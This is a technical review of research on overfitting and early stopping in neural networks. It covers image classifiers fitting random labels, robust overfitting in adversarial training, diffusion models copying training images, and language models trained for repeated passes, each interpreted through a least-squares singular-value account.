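In the 1990s many people expected large networks to overfit more than small ones. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, tested this on seven problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a car from camera images. They used 100 to 1,000 training examples and networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units. Networks that were too large did worse on only three of the problems, and the difference was small.

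They then compared an 800-unit network during training with the best smaller networks. Its predictions first came closest to those of the best 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one. Stopping the large network early therefore gave roughly the same predictions as training a smaller one. Some small networks also overtrained, so limiting the size did not remove the need to stop early. On a toy problem with 20 data points, conjugate gradients reached a lower training error than gradient descent but overfitted more. This fits the least-squares account, though they compared predictions and did not measure singular values.

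By 2017 researchers knew that deep networks could fit completely random labels and still generalise well from real ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20 and 80 per cent of the training images in a set of handwritten digits and in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

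They also trained 100 networks on real digits for a single epoch, each from different starting weights. Many digits came out right in almost every network and others in almost none, which suggests that the easy ones share patterns. When random pixels replaced the digits, how often each example came out right varied no more than expected by chance. Like early stopping, dropout reduced memorisation. It switches off random units during training, and it slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

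*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that independently trained networks can fit the same random labels perfectly and still make substantially different predictions on new inputs. In least squares, every run that starts from zero reaches the same solution, so the linear account does not capture this aspect of how these networks memorise.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training defends against this by attacking the current network at every step and training it on the altered images. The robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under attack.

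Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this error rises steeply late in training, which they called robust overfitting. In their main CIFAR-10 run, it fell to 43.2 per cent shortly after the first cut in the step size, at epoch 100, and ended at 51.4 per cent. The training loss under attack kept falling. The same thing happened on other datasets:

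| Dataset | Largest change to a colour value | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping plain adversarial training early helped as much as the newer training methods of the time. TRADES, the best known of these, had a reported robust error of 43.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training reached 42.3 per cent at its best checkpoint. The TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, the robust error rose to 50.6 per cent.

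These comparisons used the checkpoint with the lowest test error, which slightly favours early stopping. Rice and colleagues avoided this bias on a smaller network by choosing the checkpoint by its error on 1,000 held-out images. Its robust error was 46.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent for the best checkpoint. Even with well-chosen settings, penalties and data augmentation gave robust errors between 48.8 and 55.2 per cent at the end of training. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, did much better than early stopping alone, with a robust error of 40.2 per cent.

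There is strong evidence that robust test error reaches a minimum during adversarial training and that stopping there helps, but the cause of the later rise is less clear. Smoother step-size schedules gave smoother curves that still rose, so the sudden cut in step size does not explain the rise. Wider networks had lower robust error, but their error also rose late in training. The least-squares argument does not apply directly, because the attacks depend on the current weights and so the training images change at every step. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists label noise among the explanations others have proposed, and reports that the problem is worse for stronger attacks and fairly mild when the perturbation limit is 2/255.

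Robust overfitting remains unsolved. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly help. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues trained an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with different optimisers. The next table gives their results as accuracy instead of error.

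| Optimiser | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last | Ordinary accuracy, best checkpoint | Ordinary accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.8% | 41.7% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| AdamW | 39.6% | 38.6% | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Muon | 43.9% | 43.7% | 78.0% | 85.7% |

The "best checkpoint" is the one with the highest robust accuracy on a small validation set. After that checkpoint, accuracy on unaltered images kept rising under all three optimisers while robust accuracy fell. Whether to stop there therefore depends on which error matters, as it does in least squares when the reconstruction error rises much more than the prediction error.

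Muon makes the singular values of each layer's update nearly equal. Robust accuracy hardly fell after its peak with Muon, but the peak was two points lower than with SGD. In least squares, fitting all directions at the same speed also removes most of the benefit of early stopping. The resemblance may be superficial, because equalising the singular values of each layer's update does not equalise the speeds at which the network fits the singular directions of its Jacobian.

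### Classifiers that improve until they have fitted every random label

The main evidence that test error does not always rise late in training comes from ordinary image classification. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová built a training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars. They labelled the cats 1, the dogs −1 and each car 1 or −1 at random, so a network could fit the car labels only by memorising them. They tracked the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs and on the training cars. The error on the cars is about 50 per cent for a network that guesses and zero for one that has memorised every car's label.

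The simplest model was a convolutional network with random, fixed features, in which only the output layer was trained. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and two deeper residual networks, which have shortcuts around some layers. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. The networks with all layers trained ran for 1,500 epochs on the squared loss, with a constant step size and no weight decay or data augmentation. Each curve is the average of about 30 runs.

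In the frozen-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as they fitted the car labels. The larger, deeper networks had their lowest test error after fitting every car label, so stopping earlier brought no visible benefit.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then varied the experiment:

| Change | Result for the larger, deeper networks |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, shrinking step size | Test error levels off and stays there, in most cases for 2,000 epochs |
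| Smaller steps, larger batches, no momentum, or the Adam optimiser | Smaller gap between lowest and final error than in smaller or shallower networks |
| 1,536 to 9,216 training images | Test error stays close to its lowest value |
| Random labels for 10 to 80 per cent of the images | Test error stays close to its lowest value, though that value varies a lot |
| Random labels on cats and dogs instead of cars, squared loss | Lowest error again comes after fitting the random labels, but some networks then get visibly worse |
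| The same, with cross-entropy and augmentation | Test error stays close to its lowest value |

The experiments that put random labels on images of cats and dogs are the most demanding. A network might fit random labels on cars without changing its predictions for cats and dogs, but it can't separate the two tasks as easily when the mislabelled images also show cats and dogs. In these experiments, test error rises late in training for some networks, which suggests that using cars made the original experiment somewhat easier.

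The experiments report the share of new images that a network gets wrong, not the test loss, so the test loss may still have had a minimum. An overconfident network's cross-entropy on new images can rise while its error rate stays flat. The training loss was also still above zero at the end, because the networks' outputs had the correct sign for every random label but had not reached exactly 1 or −1. Test error could still rise with more training, especially since Montanari and Urbani predict that overfitting starts very late in wide networks.

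The results are nevertheless good evidence that early stopping is unnecessary for many image classifiers, even when many of the labels are random. They are consistent with the finding of Arpit and colleagues that networks learn shared patterns first, because learning the random labels afterwards can do little harm.

### A kernel with no late rise

The singular-value account can produce the same behaviour. In the kernel theory of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, early stopping helps only if b, the size of the kernel's identity part relative to its linear part, is below a threshold b_c. When 20 per cent of the labels are random, b_c is 1.45.

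The boundary follows from the filter factors. Let s be the squared singular value of a direction in the linear part. On new inputs, gradient flow moves the filter factor from 0 towards s/(s + b), and the ideal filter is proportional to s/(s + b_c). If b is below b_c, the final solution fits the weak directions too much. Gradient flow fits these directions last, so the test error rises at the end. If b is above b_c, the final solution is too heavily regularised, and stopping earlier makes this worse.

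When a kernel's b is too small, ridge regression with an added penalty of b_c − b gives exactly the ideal filter. Early stopping can only approximate that filter, because its exponential filter has a different shape.

Simulations with the full nonlinear kernel agreed with the theory. On 3,072 real images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars, some kernels showed a clear late rise in test error and others showed little or none. As the theory predicts, the kernels without a late rise were not always the most accurate.

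The theory does not explain how a deep network would acquire a suitable kernel, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not measure b in their trained networks. The experiments that varied the share of random labels also make one fixed kernel an unlikely explanation. The boundary value is 38 at 80 per cent random labels, so a kernel needs b of at least 38 to avoid a late rise in test error at every share up to that level. Such a kernel would be too heavily regularised for cleaner data: with 20 per cent random labels and five training examples per input dimension, the formulas give it a test error of 18.8 per cent, compared with 16.8 per cent for the ideal kernel. Either the networks' features adapt to the amount of noise, or the harm from overtraining is too small to see in the experiments. In the theory, that harm is a few tenths of a percentage point for some kernels.

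The theory also assumes that the rule separating the two classes points in a random direction, unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most, and that the inputs' variation is not concentrated in a few directions. Photographs probably violate both assumptions. The experiments thus show that fitting noise does not always cause a visible late rise in test error, but they neither confirm nor refute the singular-value account, which allows test error to rise or not.

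### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The network learns to do this by estimating the random noise added to training images. A network that solved its training problem perfectly would always produce one of the training images, so overfitting here means copying them.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They generated 10,000 pictures at each of many points during training. They counted a picture as copied if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

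For a network with 4 million parameters, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 150,000 steps for 512 images and almost 10 million for 32,768. The loss on new images also began to rise at a time proportional to the number of training images, somewhat before copying began. With 32,768 images, this loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps.

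The network generates good pictures without copying its training images if training stops between two times, the first when the pictures become good and the second when copying begins. The interval between them grows with the dataset. Wider networks reached both times sooner, roughly in proportion to their width, so the ratio of the two times stayed about the same for a given dataset.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later with more training images, even when every image is used at every step. The delay therefore can't be explained only by each image coming up less often in a larger dataset.

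This has a simple explanation in least squares. The earlier example of benign overfitting had one strong feature of variance 1 and many weak features whose variances added up to 10. With n examples, σ² is about n along the strong feature and stays near 10 along the directions that distinguish individual examples. The loss for these networks is an average over the examples, which divides every σ² by n. The half-fit time is then about 0.7 for the strong feature, whatever the value of n, and about 0.07n for the directions that distinguish examples, which is 70 for 1,000 examples and 700 for 10,000. Bonnaire and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a simplified diffusion model with random features, where the time scales are the inverse eigenvalues of a correlation matrix.

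Unlike the large classifiers, diffusion models cannot usually fit their training data perfectly without harm. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, proved that the training error and the error against the true distribution cannot both be small unless the number of images grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. The reason is roughly that the network has two different targets. For a given noisy image, let a be the output that the training images alone imply, and b the output that the true distribution implies. Whatever output s the network gives,

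(s − a)² + (s − b)² ≥ (a − b)²/2

so it cannot be close to both. When the noise is weak, a points towards the nearest training image and b usually does not. The two agree only if the training images already cover the space of possible images densely.

The theorem's constants make it weak for small images. It requires the number of images to be at least (8σ√d)^{−d′/2}, where σ is the smallest noise level in training, d is the number of colour values per image and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. This minimum exceeds 1 only if σ is below 1/(8√d), or about 0.0023 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Common settings have a σ of 0.0045 or more, so any number of images of this size satisfies the bound.

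A linear example makes the mechanism clearer. The network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density. For normally distributed data with mean zero, the score is the input multiplied by −1/variance. If noisy images have variance 1 in every direction, 0.01 of it from noise, the correct multiplier is −1. But in a direction where the training images do not vary, the noisy training data have variance 0.01, so a fully trained model uses −100.

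In regression, such a direction would have no singular value, so its coefficient would stay at zero. In a diffusion model, the added noise gives the direction a small singular value, so gradient flow slowly learns the wrong multiplier. The squared error along the direction starts at 1, falls to zero near time 50 as the multiplier passes −1, and ends at 99², or 9,801. Early stopping avoids nearly all of this error.

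Farghly and colleagues also trained convolutional networks of different sizes on part of CIFAR-10. At convergence, the error on new images first fell and then rose with network size, and the largest networks reproduced training images. With early stopping, the error did not grow with size. In the linear model, using the same weights for many noise levels limited overfitting much as a ridge penalty does. Diffusion models commonly share weights in this way, so early stopping is not their only protection against overfitting.

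### Language models and repeated text

Large language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. If training uses each passage only once, it is online learning, and Advani and Saxe noted that it is impossible to train for too long in that setting. The loss on each new batch, measured before the update, estimates the loss on unseen text, so the training curve is also a test curve.

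The loss can still rise for other reasons, such as steps that are too large or a change in the kind of text during training. The passages also have to be new, because a web page that appears a hundred times in a collection is read a hundred times even in a single pass through it. Changing only part of each example is not enough. Diffusion models are trained with fresh noise every time, but they still learn to copy the images, which repeat.

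A developer who runs out of new text can repeat the old text. Montanari and Urbani note that training for several epochs helps in most applications but also leads to overfitting. The four-direction example shows how both can be true. Suppose the photographer has several pictures of the same scene and cycles through them with a step size of 0.1. This is nearly the same as running gradient descent on their average, which has less noise than a single picture. The table gives the expected reconstruction error, ignoring small fluctuations from using one picture at a time.

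| Pictures | Error after one pass | Best number of passes | Lowest error | Error at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 105 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 25 | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 7 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

In every row, repeated passes over the pictures first reduce the error a lot. With more pictures, the error reaches its lowest value in fewer passes, and training past that point does less harm. At convergence, the error is 11 times its lowest value with 10 pictures but less than twice its lowest value with 1,000.

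The best number of passes also depends on the solver and the data. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, each entry in that column would be ten times larger. More pictures of the same scene add no new directions to fit, whereas each new face in the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues seems to have added its own details. With batches of 512 faces, copying started after about 150,000 passes for any dataset of at least 512 images. Text probably lies between these cases, because new passages repeat familiar grammar and facts but also contain names, numbers and phrases that occur nowhere else.

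Least squares therefore cannot predict how many passes over the training text will keep improving a language model. Many training runs shrink the step size towards zero by their planned end, so the fourth pass of a ten-pass run uses larger steps than the fourth pass of a four-pass run and may end with a different validation loss. To measure the useful number of passes fairly, each number needs a separate run, and the validation text must not contain copies of the training text.

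### Evidence about the cause

To test whether singular values cause a late rise in test error, an experiment has to measure them or change how fast the network fits different directions. Heckel and Yilmaz came closest to this when they removed double descent over training time by training some of a network's layers more slowly, though this may also have changed which solution the network reached.

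A linear model predicts that learning the shared structure takes a fixed time and that memorisation starts at a time proportional to the number of examples. The diffusion experiments found both in real networks. This is more specific support for the linear model than a U-shaped curve, though other theories might predict the same scaling.

For classifiers, one could test the account directly by computing the Jacobian at several points in training and using its singular values to predict the test error over the next stretch of training. If the account is right, the predicted error should rise late in training for the shallow networks but not for the deep ones. Recomputing the Jacobian would also show how much of the difference comes from features that change during training. The matrix JJᵀ for 7,000 images and one output has 49 million entries, which is small enough to decompose on an ordinary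 computer.
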